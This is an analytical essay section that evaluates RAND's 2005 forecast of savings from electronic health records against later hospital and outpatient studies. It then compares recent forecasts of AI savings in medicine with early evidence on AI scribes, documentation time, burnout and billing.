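Total health spending can't show whether the savings RAND forecast occurred, because they were too small to see in the total. Critics of the forecast often cite the rise in American health spending from $2 trillion in 2005 to $2.8 trillion in 2013, and Kellermann and Jones put both numbers on a slide about what had happened since RAND's paper. Under RAND's schedule, however, savings in 2013 would have been only about $50 billion. If the forecast had been exactly right, spending would still have risen by $800 billion, to $2.8 trillion instead of $2.85 trillion.

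The same totals can be used to argue the opposite. Health spending had grown by about 7 percent a year in the decade before 2005. At that rate it would have reached about $3.4 trillion in 2013, about $600 billion more than was actually spent. Crediting EHRs with that difference would be the same mistake as blaming them for the $800 billion. The country had been through a deep recession, many expensive drugs had lost their patents, and few hospitals had an EHR for most of that period.

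To tell whether EHRs reduced spending, researchers have to compare what providers spent with what the same providers would have spent in the same years without the technology. Nobody can observe the second amount, so researchers estimate it from providers that had not yet adopted an EHR. Spending in the two groups has to follow similar trends before adoption, or the comparison will reflect differences that already existed. The study has to continue past the installation period, when costs are highest, and count both the cost of the system and any savings that go to others, such as another hospital that no longer has to repeat a scan.

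The answer also depends on whether a study measures costs, charges or spending. A hospital's costs are what it pays for staff, supplies and equipment. Its charges are the list prices on its bills, which few insurers pay in full. Spending is what insurers and patients pay. An EHR could therefore lower a hospital's costs without lowering Medicare's spending.

Hospitals with an EHR are now hard to compare well with hospitals without one, because over 99 percent have one. The strongest studies of total costs use data from before 2010, when many hospitals still had no EHR. Their findings cover older software at hospitals that chose to buy it, and later systems may have done better or worse.

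### What happened to hospital costs

Himmelstein and Woolhandler, who had called RAND's forecast hype in 2005, published one of the first national comparisons with Wright in 2009. *Hospital Computing and the Costs and Quality of Care* scored about 4,000 hospitals on their use of 24 computer applications between 2003 and 2007. Hospitals with higher scores had slightly higher costs, but the correlation was only 0.06, so computing accounted for less than half a percent of the variation between hospitals. After adjusting for other differences, such as size and teaching status, the researchers found no relationship between computing and total costs. Administrative costs rose faster at the hospitals that were adding computers fastest.

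That last finding counts against the idea that computers were quickly reducing paperwork. It doesn't show that computers caused the increase, because an expanding hospital probably hires administrators and buys software at the same time. The study also mixes hospitals that had used a system for years with hospitals still installing one.

Leila Agha's *The Effects of Health Information Technology on the Costs and Quality of Medical Care* (2014) addressed more of these problems by comparing each hospital with itself before and after adoption. Agha used 2.5 million Medicare admissions at about 3,900 hospitals from 1998 to 2005. Charges rose by 1.3 percent after hospitals adopted electronic records or decision support, with no sign of savings even five years later. The p-value was 0.056, which implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to an increase of about 2.6 percent. Deaths,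 readmissions and drug injuries hardly changed.

Charges can rise because patients get more services or because the hospital records more of what it does, so the 1.3 percent increase may not reflect higher costs. It is still hard to reconcile with large savings, because hospitals that had cut the length of stays by 15 percent and ordered fewer tests would have had fewer days and tests to bill for.

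Some hospitals did save money, which an average can hide. Dranove, Forman and colleagues (2014), in *The Trillion Dollar Conundrum*, examined the operating costs of thousands of hospitals from 1996 to 2009 and found that costs tended to rise when a hospital first adopted an EHR. After three years, costs at hospitals in places with many information technology workers were about 3 percent lower than they would have been without the EHR. Elsewhere, they were up to 4 percent higher, even after six years.

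This is probably the most useful of the hospital studies, because it tracked costs past the installation period and operating costs include much of what a hospital spends on the system. It partly supports RAND's forecast by showing that an EHR can lower a hospital's total costs. But RAND forecast hospital savings of $58.6 billion, nearly a tenth of what American hospitals then cost to run. Even the hospitals in the best locations saved only about a third of that share.

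In *The Impact of Health Information Technology on Hospital Productivity*, Lee, McCullough and Town (2013) estimated how much staff, buildings, equipment and information technology each added to the output of California hospitals from 1997 to 2007. They measured output as value added, which is revenue minus the cost of purchased supplies. An extra dollar of information technology had a high return. But although hospitals more than tripled their use of it, the increase explained only about 6 percent of the growth in value added. Nearly all the growth came from using more staff and equipment, and hospitals got little better at turning these into care.

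The two results are consistent because technology was a small part of what hospitals used. A hypothetical hospital that spends 2 percent of its budget on software and gets back twice that amount has made a good investment, but its net gain is only 2 percent of its budget. Value added also depends on revenue, so software that helps a hospital collect more from insurers can look productive without saving the country money.

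Comparisons of this kind miss savings at other hospitals. *The Spillover Effects of Health IT Investments on Regional Healthcare Costs* (Atasoy, Chen and Ganju, 2018) found that an EHR raised costs at the hospital that adopted it but lowered them at neighbouring hospitals. The savings were linked to hospitals sharing patients and information, which makes sense if the neighbouring hospitals can use the adopting hospital's records.

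If an EHR raises one hospital's costs by 1 percent and lowers a similar neighbour's by 1 percent, a researcher who compares the two will find that the EHR raised costs by 2 percent, although their combined spending has not changed. The studies above could therefore be too pessimistic. Lee, McCullough and Town looked for benefits from competitors' technology and found no convincing evidence of them, but competitors may not share records. Spillovers between hospitals are a good reason not to treat a 1 percent rise at adopting hospitals as a 1 percent rise for the country, but a much weaker reason to believe in savings of 10 percent.

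One study did produce a figure near RAND's forecast. *Association of Electronic Health Records With Cost Savings in a National Sample* reported that patients in hospitals with advanced EHRs cost 9.66 percent less in 2009 than patients elsewhere. The researchers matched patients and hospitals on many characteristics, but they had only one year of data, so they could not check whether these hospitals were already cheaper before buying the software. Agha, and separately Dranove and colleagues, followed hospitals over time and found no savings of that size. The simplest explanation is that well-run hospitals bought advanced systems early.

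Reviews of the literature sound more positive than the large comparisons. *The Value of Electronic Health Records*, a systematic review of research since the HITECH Act, found that most studies with financial results reported some improvement. In one result it describes, costs rose during installation and returned to their old level after six months, which is good news for a hospital manager but isn't a saving. Counting studies gives a narrow result, such as the cost of medication orders, the same weight as a result for a hospital's whole budget. The review also found mixed results, including a study in which hospitals that adopted more EHR functions spent no less per patient day.

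### Doctors' offices in Massachusetts

The best evidence for savings comes from doctors' offices. In the mid-2000s the Massachusetts eHealth Collaborative, a nonprofit organisation, paid for EHRs in three communities. Six communities that had applied but not been chosen served as a comparison group. *Effect of Electronic Health Records on Health Care Costs* (Adler-Milstein, Salzberg, Franz and colleagues, 2013) used insurance claims from 2005 to 2009 for 47,979 patients in the pilot communities and 130,603 in the others. Both groups had wanted the technology, so a difference in their costs is less likely to come from enthusiasm for computers rather than from the EHRs.

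Outpatient costs grew more slowly in the pilot communities after their 806 clinicians adopted EHRs. The projected savings were $4.69 per patient per month, or about 3 percent of outpatient costs, with a 95 percent confidence interval from $1.09 to $8.45. Scans accounted for $1.61 of the savings. Adler-Milstein is quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *EHRs May Slow the Rise of Outpatient Healthcare Costs, Study Says* as saying that this "does not mean that the costs went down" but that they rose less quickly than in the other communities, so an insurer comparing its bills from one year to the next would still have seen an increase.

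The study found no clear effect on total costs, which include hospital stays. The interval runs from savings of $21.95 per patient per month to an extra cost of $1.53. Most of that range is savings, and a larger study might have confirmed them. But the interval is wide enough to be compatible with RAND's forecast, with much larger savings, or with none.

Other communities might save less. The Collaborative did not choose these communities at random, and it gave the practices a lot of help with installation, so Adler-Milstein and colleagues thought the result might be a best case. The savings were calculated before subtracting the cost of the EHRs. At that rate of savings, it would take seven years of savings to pay for five years of costs, according to AJMC's *EHRs Show Mixed Results on Cost Reduction Effects*. The savings went to insurers and patients, while the practices would normally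 have had to pay for the systems.

A Danish study, *Evaluation of an Electronic Health Record System With a Disease Management Program*, tested an EHR system combined with a programme for managing type 2 diabetes, which is closer to what RAND hoped for in chronic disease. The patients' costs for emergency hospital visits were 6.4 percent lower, but their costs in general practice were 3.2 percent higher. This would fit with doctors seeing their patients more often and some patients avoiding an emergency, and the programme may well be worth running for the patients' sake. Total costs changed by −0.1 percent, with an interval from −2.1 to 1.9 percent. That interval is narrow enough to rule out savings of much more than 2 percent for these patients, at least in Denmark during the study period.

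### How much the country could have saved

Applying each of these percentages to American spending in 2005 gives rough national figures. Hospital care cost about $600 billion that year, somewhat over half of it for inpatient stays. Outpatient care and prescription drugs cost about $800 billion. None of the researchers made these calculations, which require assuming that what happened in one group of providers would happen everywhere.

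| Study | Effect | National equivalent ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Dranove and colleagues, places with many IT workers | Hospital costs about 3% lower | 18 saved |
| Dranove and colleagues, other places | Hospital costs up to 4% higher | 24 added |
| Agha | Inpatient charges 1.3% higher | 4 added, if costs rose as much as charges |
| *Association of Electronic Health Records With Cost Savings in a National Sample* | Inpatient costs 9.66% lower | 32 saved |
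| Adler-Milstein and colleagues | Outpatient costs 3% lower | 25 saved, with a range from 6 to 45 |

The outpatient figure is surprisingly close to RAND's forecast of $18.7 billion a year from cheaper drugs and fewer tests and scans outside hospitals, which are the savings that would appear in insurance claims. The match is partly luck, since RAND expected most of that money to come from drugs and the clearest savings in Massachusetts were on scans. But it suggests that RAND's forecast for doctors' offices was at least possible in a well-supported project. Most of the missing savings are those RAND forecast for hospitals.

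At the running costs that Fleming and colleagues measured, a system for each of the roughly 360,000 physicians who lacked one would cost about $6 billion a year, which would reduce the $25 billion in outpatient savings to $19 billion. If every hospital also did as well as those in the best locations, the country would save about $37 billion a year. If hospitals did as badly as those in the other locations and outpatient savings were at the bottom of their range, the country would spend about $24 billion more. RAND's equivalent figure is a net saving of about $73 billion a year, its $81 billion minus an average of $8 billion for the systems.

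The hospital study with the largest savings and the top of the range for Massachusetts together give $77 billion before the cost of the office systems, enough to reach RAND's number. That total is right only if the hospital study, a comparison from a single year, is right, the studies that followed hospitals over time are wrong, and the savings reported from the Massachusetts pilot are too low by almost half.

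More plausibly, hospital costs changed little on average and doctors' offices saved less than the pilot did. Net savings would then be between zero and about $20 billion a year, at most a quarter of the forecast. The budget office's estimate for the HITECH Act implied that each additional EHR would save about a fifth as much as RAND expected. Nationwide, that would be about $16 billion a year, near the top of this range.

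## Competing explanations for the missing savings

RAND's researchers stood by the 2005 forecast and blamed the missing savings on the design of the systems and the way providers used them. That explanation is probably right for some of the smaller items, but most of the missing savings were in hospitals, where the forecast was too high from the start.

Several explanations could be true at once, so it helps to ask what each one predicts that the others do not.

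| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Poor implementation | Savings appear once providers have usable, connected systems and have reorganised their work |
| Errors in the forecast | Even providers that use good systems well save much less than RAND expected |
| Payment | Providers that keep what they save do save, and others do not |
| Delay | A provider's costs rise at first and fall years later |
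| Better care instead of lower costs | Patients do better while costs stay the same |

### Poor implementation

In RAND's 2013 reassessment, Arthur Kellermann and Spencer Jones named four obstacles: providers had been slow to adopt EHRs, the software was hard to use, systems did not exchange data, and hospitals and practices had not changed the way they worked.

Slow adoption could explain the missing savings in hospitals for only a few years. By 2018, 98 percent of hospitals had an EHR, yet the average stay in 2019 was still 4.7 days.

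Kellermann and Jones compared the electronic records of 2013 to frequent-flyer cards, which tie a customer to one airline, and said they should work across systems, as bank cards work across banks. Software companies had little reason to change this. Three of them held over 65 percent of the market, according to *The Impact of Healthcare IT on Clinical Quality, Productivity and Workers* (Bronsoler, Doyle and Van Reenen, 2021), a review of the medical and economic literature. Hospitals also find it expensive to switch from a system that connects badly with its competitors.

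Poor data exchange is a good explanation for why Walker and colleagues' forecast failed, since that forecast was entirely about exchange, but not for why RAND's did. Girosi and colleagues wrote that none of RAND's efficiency savings depended on sharing records between organisations. That claim is hard to reconcile with RAND's 2005 paper, which defined potential savings as those from connected systems, but it is consistent with RAND's evidence, most of which came from single organisations.

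The software was hard to use. Conversable Economist's *Why Has Health Information Technology Been Ineffective?* (2013) quotes the reassessment's statement that "few IT vendors make products that are easy to use". But the doctors' extra time, at perhaps $6.2 billion a year, is a small part of $81 billion. The burden also depends on the doctor's specialty. Bronsoler and colleagues summarise a study in which Bhargava and Mishra followed 87 doctors at 12 clinics. After the installation phase, internists, who mostly look things up, did 1 percent more billable work. Paediatricians and family doctors, who enter a lot of information, did 2 and 5 percent less respectively.

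The remaining explanation is the way providers work. Economists use the term "complementary changes" for the changes in work, staffing, skills or payment that a technology needs before it pays off. There is decent evidence that these matter in medicine. Hitt and Tambe studied 304 nursing homes in New York State and found that productivity rose by about 1 percent after a home installed an EHR. Bronsoler and colleagues report that the gain was 1.5 percent or more for homes that scored one standard deviation higher on a scale of work organisation, which covered practices such as teamwork and staff involvement in decisions. The homes that adopted early may have been improving anyway. Even if EHRs caused all of these gains, they are far smaller than the nearly 10 percent that RAND forecast for hospitals.

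### Errors in the forecast

If RAND's forecast itself was wrong, well-run providers should also have saved less than expected. Dranove and colleagues found such a shortfall even among hospitals in the best locations, which saved only about a third of what RAND forecast.

The largest errors should also be where the evidence was weakest, and this is roughly what happened. RAND had eleven findings on transcription, where costs fell, and only three on nursing time, where hours rose instead of falling.

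RAND's estimate of savings from shorter hospital stays depends heavily on two choices. Excluding Maimonides, the award-winning hospital, lowers the estimate from $36.7 billion to $18.8 billion. If the last days of a stay are also cheap, so that a 20 percent shorter stay costs only 6 percent less, it falls to about $7.5 billion. The 6 percent comes from an invented example, and the true figure may well be higher. But together these two changes remove more than a third of RAND's $80.9 billion total, and neither depends on whether the software was installed or how well it worked.

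Readers could have made both corrections before the result was known, the first in 2005 from RAND's own list of findings and the second in 2008, when the Congressional Budget Office published the argument for it.

The forecast's errors do not explain all of the missing savings. The Case Western researchers found shorter stays only at hospitals that met the government's highest standard of use, as we would expect if implementation also matters.

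### Payment

If fee-for-service is the reason the savings never came, organisations that keep what they save should have done much better.

Payment rules are a poor explanation for the missing savings from shorter hospital stays and reduced nursing time, because Medicare already paid a fixed amount per stay, which let hospitals keep most of any such savings. Those two items made up most of the total savings RAND forecast, and they are the ones that most clearly failed to appear.

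Kaiser Permanente offers a better test for doctors' offices, because it keeps what it saves and, according to ASCO Connection, pays its doctors a salary. *The Kaiser Permanente Electronic Health Record* (2009) reports that in Kaiser's Hawaii region, which had about 225,000 members, office visits per member fell by 26.2 percent between 2004 and 2007, after adjustment for age and sex. Scheduled phone visits rose more than eightfold, and secure e-mail, which began in late 2005, rose nearly sixfold.

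An independent practice would have lost a lot of money if it had cut office visits as Kaiser did. CBS News' *Kaiser Study on EHR Efficiency* argued that EHRs might add little efficiency elsewhere unless American health care was restructured. Kaiser's study supports the payment explanation, but it had no comparison group and counted visits rather than costs, and phone calls take up doctors' time too. Its most striking result, the avoided office visits, was also not among RAND's ten categories.

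Kaiser did less well on items that RAND had included in its forecast. Garrido and colleagues found no reduction in duplicate laboratory tests in two other Kaiser regions. According to a study that Bronsoler and colleagues cite, Kaiser had to find other jobs for its chart-room staff when it stopped using paper charts. That helped win the staff's cooperation, but it meant that Kaiser cut its payroll by less than the saved work would have allowed, even though it would have kept the savings.

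Kaiser also studied 169,711 patients with diabetes from 2004 to 2009. Fierce Healthcare's *EHR use reduces ED visits, hospitalizations* reports that emergency visits fell 5.5 percent and hospital stays 5.2 percent, with no significant change in office visits. In Kaiser Permanente's *KP scientists on electronic health records*, one of the researchers attributed the reductions to the way staff used the data to contact patients. Because Kaiser had both the right payment arrangement and reorganised work, its results cannot show which made the difference.

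The VA, which has a fixed budget, is another test. Healthcare Innovation's *CITL projects $3.09 billion in net value from VA* describes a study of the VA's investment in health information technology, which cost $4.07 billion over ten years and produced an estimated $7.16 billion in value. The VA was spending very roughly $25 billion a year on medical care at the time, so the value was about 3 percent of its spending, or a little over 1 percent after costs. The 3 percent is not far below RAND's 4 percent. But the $7.16 billion is also a projection, and it includes the value of better care. It comes from the Center for Information Technology Leadership, which had also produced the $77.8 billion forecast, and Gever (2010) reports that the VA commissioned the work.

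England's National Health Service, which has a single public payer and no American-style fee-for-service system, spent about $16 billion on a national electronic records programme that started in 2002 and failed. Bronsoler and colleagues take this as a sign that the problems go deeper than the peculiarities of American health care. The failure is good evidence that public funding does not guarantee a working system, but it is weaker evidence about savings because hospitals never received the software that was supposed to produce them.

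General practice abroad might be more informative. *The Delayed Promise of Health-Care IT*, an essay by Kellermann and Jones reprinted in The New Dawn, says that nearly all primary care doctors in Britain, Australia and New Zealand already used electronic records by 2013, but it gives no evidence on savings there. The essay lists Canada among the countries that lagged behind. Canada would be an imperfect test anyway, because its public insurance pays many doctors for each service. Projections of EHR savings in Canada do not help either, because they have to assume the effect we want to test.

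### Delay

Another argument for patience came from RAND, whose *Productivity Gains from Health IT Must Await Bigger Changes to Health System* (2012) compares medicine with the industries that bought computers in the 1970s and 1980s and at first saw little gain in productivity. Economists call this the productivity paradox. In *Unraveling the IT Productivity Paradox* (2012), Jones, Heaton and colleagues argued that the gains in health care would probably come from redesigning care, and that researchers might need new ways to measure them.

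Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson set out a mechanism for such delays, which they called the productivity J-curve because measured productivity dips before it rises. Suppose a hospital has 100 staff who treat 10,000 patients a year, or 100 patients each. It buys a new system, and ten of the staff spend a year redesigning the wards around it while the other 90 treat 9,000 patients. Measured productivity falls to 90 patients per worker, which makes the hospital look worse than it is because nobody counts the redesign as output. The next year all 100 staff treat 11,000 patients. Measured productivity rises to 110, which makes the hospital look better than it is because the figure leaves out the earlier investment in the redesign.

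The usual historical example is the electric motor, whose slow spread the economic historian Paul David described in 1990. In a steam-powered factory, machines had to stand near the engine. According to History News Network, owners first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor, which barely improved productivity. Much later they built single-storey factories in which each worker had a small motor and the machines stood in the order of the work. Workers could make more decisions, so they needed more training and different contracts.

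*The Dynamo & the Computer*, a summary of David's paper, puts about 40 years between the first central power station in 1881 and the productivity gains of the 1920s. In that decade, annual growth in American manufacturing productivity was about 5 percentage points higher than in the decade before. David linked about half of that increase to new electric motors.

On this view, an EHR that reproduces the paper chart on a screen is like the large motor in the old factory. The comparison is reasonable, but it could also be made for technologies that never pay off. *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* (2026) warns that delayed gains "cannot be assumed whenever performance is initially weak". A fall in costs at providers that have had a system for years would support the delay explanation.

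The evidence for a J-curve, in which costs rise before they fall, is mixed. Dranove and colleagues found this pattern, but only in places with many information technology workers. Agha found the opposite in one measure. Bronsoler and colleagues report that Medicare patients' spending in the year after a hospital admission kept growing for four years after the hospital adopted the technology, until it was 4 percent higher. The VA's figures fit a J-curve, but its benefits were estimated with a model. Gever reports an initial loss of about $1 billion, then net benefits of more than $500 million a year from 2001 to 2007.

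Two decades is long enough to judge RAND's forecast, which allowed 15 years for the savings to build up and has failed on that schedule. The technology could still pay off later, since most hospitals got an EHR only after 2010, and 40 years from then would be the 2050s. But Wishard Memorial was testing order entry by the early 1990s and the VA has had electronic records for over 30 years, so the longest-standing users should be well past the dip by now. The Health Care Blog predicted that the benefits "will almost surely spread to most hospitals", but this will be hard to test because hardly any hospitals without an EHR are left for comparison.

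### Better care instead of lower costs

Hospitals may have used the time and information they gained from electronic records to treat patients better. Findings in medical journals are favourable. One review that Bronsoler and colleagues cite found benefits in 30 of 37 studies published from 2011 to 2017, and no harm in any. But most studies of this kind compare providers at one point in time, which is weak evidence that the records caused the benefits.

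Economists who followed hospitals over time found smaller effects. Bronsoler and colleagues describe several of their studies:

- Agha found no effect on deaths among Medicare patients on average.
- McCullough and colleagues found fewer deaths from pneumonia and heart failure, but only among the sickest 30 to 40 percent of patients. These patients see many different doctors and nurses, so good records should help them most.
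- Lin and colleagues studied 15 common conditions from 2008 to 2013. Deaths fell after hospitals added EHR functions, but only after several years.
- Miller and Tucker found that a 10 percent increase in EHR adoption reduced deaths of newborns by 3 percent.

The last result is surprisingly large. If it means ten percentage points, raising the share of hospitals with an EHR from its 2006 level of 38 percent to nearly 100 percent would prevent almost a fifth of newborn deaths. But Miller and Tucker took unusual care to establish cause and effect. They used changes in state privacy laws, which made EHRs less attractive to hospitals for reasons unrelated to newborn health, and got a similar but less precise result.

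Chan and colleagues used another natural experiment. Chance largely determines which ambulance company answers a call, and the company affects which hospital the patient goes to. Patients who happened to reach the hospital they normally used were more likely to survive, but only in the years after the HITECH Act. A plausible reason is that the doctors there could now read their records. The researchers regarded this as suggestive evidence.

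Better care might justify the cost of EHRs even without savings. Lee, Kuo and Goodwin found that the 30-day death rate fell by 0.18 percentage points at hospitals that adopted an EHR, relative to other hospitals. Across about 10.9 million Medicare stays a year, that would mean about 20,000 fewer deaths a year. If each of those patients lived five more years, and a year of life is worth $100,000, the benefit would be about $10 billion a year.

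RAND expected the systems to cost an average of $8 billion a year, and the running costs measured in Texas practices would raise that to about $12.5 billion. The value of a fall in deaths of this size would therefore roughly equal the cost of the technology. But if the patients lived only one more year, the benefit would be $2 billion, and if Agha is right about the average patient, it could be close to zero. Benefits to newborns and other patients under 65 would add to the total. Better care is probably the best argument for having bought the systems, but it would not reduce anyone's premiums, and patients who live longer need more care.

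### Whether a conditional forecast can fail

Hillestad and colleagues wrote that they had estimated "what could happen with HIT and appropriate changes in health care". Kellermann and Jones relied on this sentence in 2013 when they wrote that the predictions had not come true, but "not because of shortcomings" in Hillestad and colleagues' analysis.

RAND forecast savings of $81 billion if electronic health records were widely adopted and appropriate changes were made. If those changes never happened, the absence of the savings neither disproves nor supports the forecast. Kellermann and Jones could fairly say that nobody had met RAND's conditions, but they had no basis for concluding that the analysis was sound, because that requires evidence from places where the conditions held.

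A conditional forecast can be proven wrong if its makers say in advance which changes it depends on and how to tell whether a provider has made them. Researchers can then check the forecast against providers that have. The words "appropriate" and "effectively" are too vague for this. RAND listed some of the changes but did not attribute any part of the $81 billion to them.

The forecast's inputs can also be checked before its conditions are met. The claim that order entry shortens stays by 15 percent came from three organisations that had worked in the ordinary American system, two of them with order entry and nothing like a national network. If those hospitals could shorten stays without the appropriate changes, other hospitals should have been able to as well, unless the three were a poor guide to the rest.

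Even RAND's own staff misstated the forecast's condition. In The New Dawn's reprint, Kellermann and Jones say that the 2005 team projected savings of more than $80 billion a year if health care could match the gains from computers in other industries. The comparison with other industries had produced much larger figures.

RAND and the politicians who cited its forecast share responsibility for dropping the condition. RAND stated it in the paper's abstract, which is more than many forecasters do, but left it off the opening slide of its presentation in Washington. Politicians then used the figure as a promise. They had less excuse after the budget office's warning in May 2008, and RAND could have responded to that warning by telling them to stop using the figure that way, instead of defending it.

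RAND could have made the condition harder to leave out by publishing a second estimate of the savings if payment and working practices stayed the same. Readers would then have seen how much of the $81 billion depended on changes that buying software could not bring about.

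## Forecasts of savings from AI in medicine and the first results

In 2023 three McKinsey consultants and the Harvard economist David Cutler estimated that AI could cut American health spending by 5 to 10 percent within five years. Cutler had also helped bring RAND's forecast into Obama's 2008 campaign. AI scribes, the most widely used product so far, save doctors a modest amount of time and make their work less tiring, but doctors who use them also bill more. Nobody has yet shown that AI has lowered total health spending.

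### How the 2023 forecast works

Sahni, Stein and colleagues (2023), in *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Healthcare Spending*, estimated that AI could save a net $200 billion to $360 billion a year, in 2019 dollars, with technology that already existed. They divided the work of hospitals, physician groups and private insurers into "domains", each with several uses for AI. A hospital might use it to fill gaps in the operating room schedule, predict which patients are about to get worse, or assign billing codes. An insurer might use it to process claims or detect fraud.

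The calculation resembles RAND's. For hospitals, the base cost is revenue of $1,192 billion minus profits of $96 billion, or $1,096 billion. Sahni and colleagues split this into administration ($250 billion), clinical labour ($508 billion) and other medical costs ($338 billion). For each domain they multiplied the relevant part by a percentage saved, after allowing for the yearly cost of running the AI. In their worked example, improvements in quality and safety save 2 to 4 percent of clinical labour, which they give as $15 billion to $25 billion a year. (The exact product is $10 billion to $20 billion, so they must have rounded heavily.)

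| Group | Costs in 2019 ($ billion) | Net savings ($ billion a year) | Share of savings from administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | 1,135 | 80–110 | 20% |
| Hospitals | 1,096 | 60–120 | 40% |
| Physician groups | 711 | 20–60 | 50% |
| Public insurers | 511 | 30–40 | 20% |
| Other care, such as dentists and home health | 817 | 10–30 | 50% |
| **Total** | | **200–360** | **35%** |

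RAND published the findings behind its percentages, but Sahni and colleagues based theirs on their own experience with healthcare organisations, which outsiders can't check. They acknowledged this and warned that their evidence was less rigorous than economists are used to.

Their case studies show that a good result does not always save money. One hospital's virtual agent cut calls to its call centre by nearly 30 percent, but managers moved the staff to other tasks. Another hospital gained 30 percent more open time in its operating rooms. It had been losing surgery to competitors, so it presumably wanted the time for more operations, which add to spending. One insurer did save money with fraud software, about 0.5 percent of its medical costs. If every private insurer saved the same share, the total would be about $5 billion a year.

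The forecast assumes full adoption, although Sahni and colleagues thought that fewer than 10 percent of healthcare organisations had fully built AI into their work. It also leaves out set-up costs of 1 to 1.5 times the yearly savings, or $200 billion to $540 billion. If the savings were real, they would repay these costs within a year and a half, so the percentages saved matter much more than the set-up costs.

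The total may also count some savings twice. The paper lists preventing readmissions as a use of AI for hospitals, physician groups and insurers. If avoiding a stay saves a hospital $14,000 and the insurer $15,000, adding the two gives $29,000 for one avoided stay. The costs in the table add up to about $4.3 trillion, more than the $3.8 trillion the country spent on health care in 2019, because most of what insurers pay out goes to hospitals and doctors. Roughly $90 billion to $120 billion of the forecast savings come from insurers' medical costs, and the paper describes no correction for overlap. Some of these savings, such as those on fraud, would not overlap.

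Sahni and colleagues excluded marketing because one organisation's gain there is usually another's loss. Yet they included software that assigns billing codes and contests insurers' refusals to pay. Such software can reduce clerical work but can also raise what insurers pay, and the forecast doesn't subtract that increase from the savings. RAND's forecast didn't subtract it either.

In *Comment on “The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Care Spending”*, Chan (2024), a physician and economist at Stanford, objected that the original paper blamed slow adoption of AI on management problems found in any industry. He expected hospitals and insurers to use AI for their own benefit, which would not necessarily lower costs under fee-for-service. He gave health information technology as a cautionary example.

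### Newer forecasts

Some newer forecasts are for higher costs. In *Thinking About the Impact of AI on U.S. Health Care Costs*, Kocher, Zhao and Duffy argue that AI is more likely to raise total costs than lower them in the short to medium term, though patients would get better care and easier access to it. Their reasons are fee-for-service payment and the dominance of a few large hospital groups and insurers, which face little pressure to cut prices. They call this a thought exercise, so it is no better tested than the optimistic forecast.

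The accounting and consulting firm PwC expects medical costs in employer health plans to rise by 9 percent in 2027, according to Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026). PwC counts the AI documentation software that doctors and hospitals use among the largest causes of the increase, and DHInsights' *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026) describes AI coding tools as the fastest-rising cause. The 9 percent covers all causes, so it is not an estimate of how much AI adds to costs.

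Companies expect AI to save them money, but much less than Sahni and colleagues forecast in 2023. UnitedHealth, the largest American insurer, projects savings of nearly $1 billion from AI in 2026, and the hospital chain HCA expects about $400 million, according to PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill*. These savings are roughly 0.2 percent of UnitedHealth's revenue, which is well over $400 billion a year, and 0.5 percent of HCA's, which is about $75 billion. The 2023 forecast was that private insurers would save 7 to 10 percent of their costs and hospitals 5 to 11 percent by about 2028. The companies may well save more as they adopt more AI, but their savings would have to grow much faster to meet that forecast.

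### Time and exhaustion

Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to use one of two AI scribes, Nabla or DAX Copilot, or to write notes as usual (summarised in Xi, 2026, *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*). Nabla cut the time doctors spent on notes by about 10 percent compared with the control group, while DAX Copilot made no clear difference. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, which limited the possible savings, and both products made clinically significant errors.

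Doctors still felt that their work was easier. On a 400-point scale of task load, scores fell by 39.9 points with DAX Copilot and 31.7 with Nabla, according to the systematic review *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*. DAX Copilot brought more relief even though it saved no measurable time, so the benefit apparently comes from something other than saved time, perhaps from not having to remember and type while the patient is talking.

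*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a larger before-and-after study at six health systems, found that the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 percent after 30 days. The study had no control group, so enthusiasm for a new tool could explain some of the fall.

Estimates of the time saved vary enormously. In the five-hospital study that RheumNow reported, the 16 minutes a day that clinicians saved on documentation come to nearly 60 hours a year. GAO cites a study with a saving of two minutes per appointment, which would be about 110 hours a year for a doctor with 15 appointments a day. But PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026) puts the saving at about two hours per physician a *year*. (PHTI is the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates health technology.)

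PHTI's figure comes from Kaiser doctors in Northern California, who used a scribe about 2.5 million times in a little over a year. With some 7,000 doctors, that is roughly 350 uses each, or only one or two patients a day. Light use explains only part of the gap, because two hours saved per year is only about 20 seconds per use.

Reviews that pool the studies are inconclusive. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a meta-analysis of 14 studies, most of low quality, that found a moderate reduction in documentation workload. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden* gives a smaller pooled estimate of time saved, with an uncertainty range from a large saving to a substantial loss.

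AI scribes may also create work for other people, who have to read longer notes, as they do with templates. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) describes a study in which clinicians who used scribes spent modestly less time on documentation but produced longer notes.

Less burnout could save money even if doctors don't work faster. *Beyond Time Saved* puts the cost of burnout at $4.6 billion a year, because exhausted doctors quit or cut their hours. If scribes reduced that cost by a quarter, about as much as burnout fell in the six-system study, the country would save a little over $1 billion a year before paying for the scribes. Less burnout would be good for doctors and patients, but the savings would be less than 1 percent of the low end of the 2023 forecast.

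### More visits and higher bills

The best evidence on revenue comes from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 UCSF doctors who adopted a scribe with 867 who did not, over nearly 1.2 million visits between January 2023 and April 2025. UCSF reports that the adopters saw 0.80 more patients a week than the others, a 2.8 percent increase. They also billed 1.81 more relative value units a week, a 5.8 percent increase worth $3,044 a year for each doctor at Medicare's 2025 rates.

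About half of the extra revenue therefore comes from seeing more patients, which is a real gain in output. The other half comes from billing more units per visit. The adopters may have provided more services or billed the same services under higher codes, and Holmgren says the study can't show which. Insurers did not refuse a larger share of the adopters' claims, which suggests that the notes supported the codes. It does not suggest that patients got more care.

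The $3,044 may be too low. UCSF's figures imply that doctors billed about 1.1 units per visit before they had a scribe, but Medicare counts a common office visit as 2.75 units. The researchers probably included only the part of each visit's units that pays for the doctor's own work, which is about 1.3 for a common visit. If so, the full payment rose by roughly twice as much. But the adopters were volunteers at one health system, and some may have planned to see more patients anyway.

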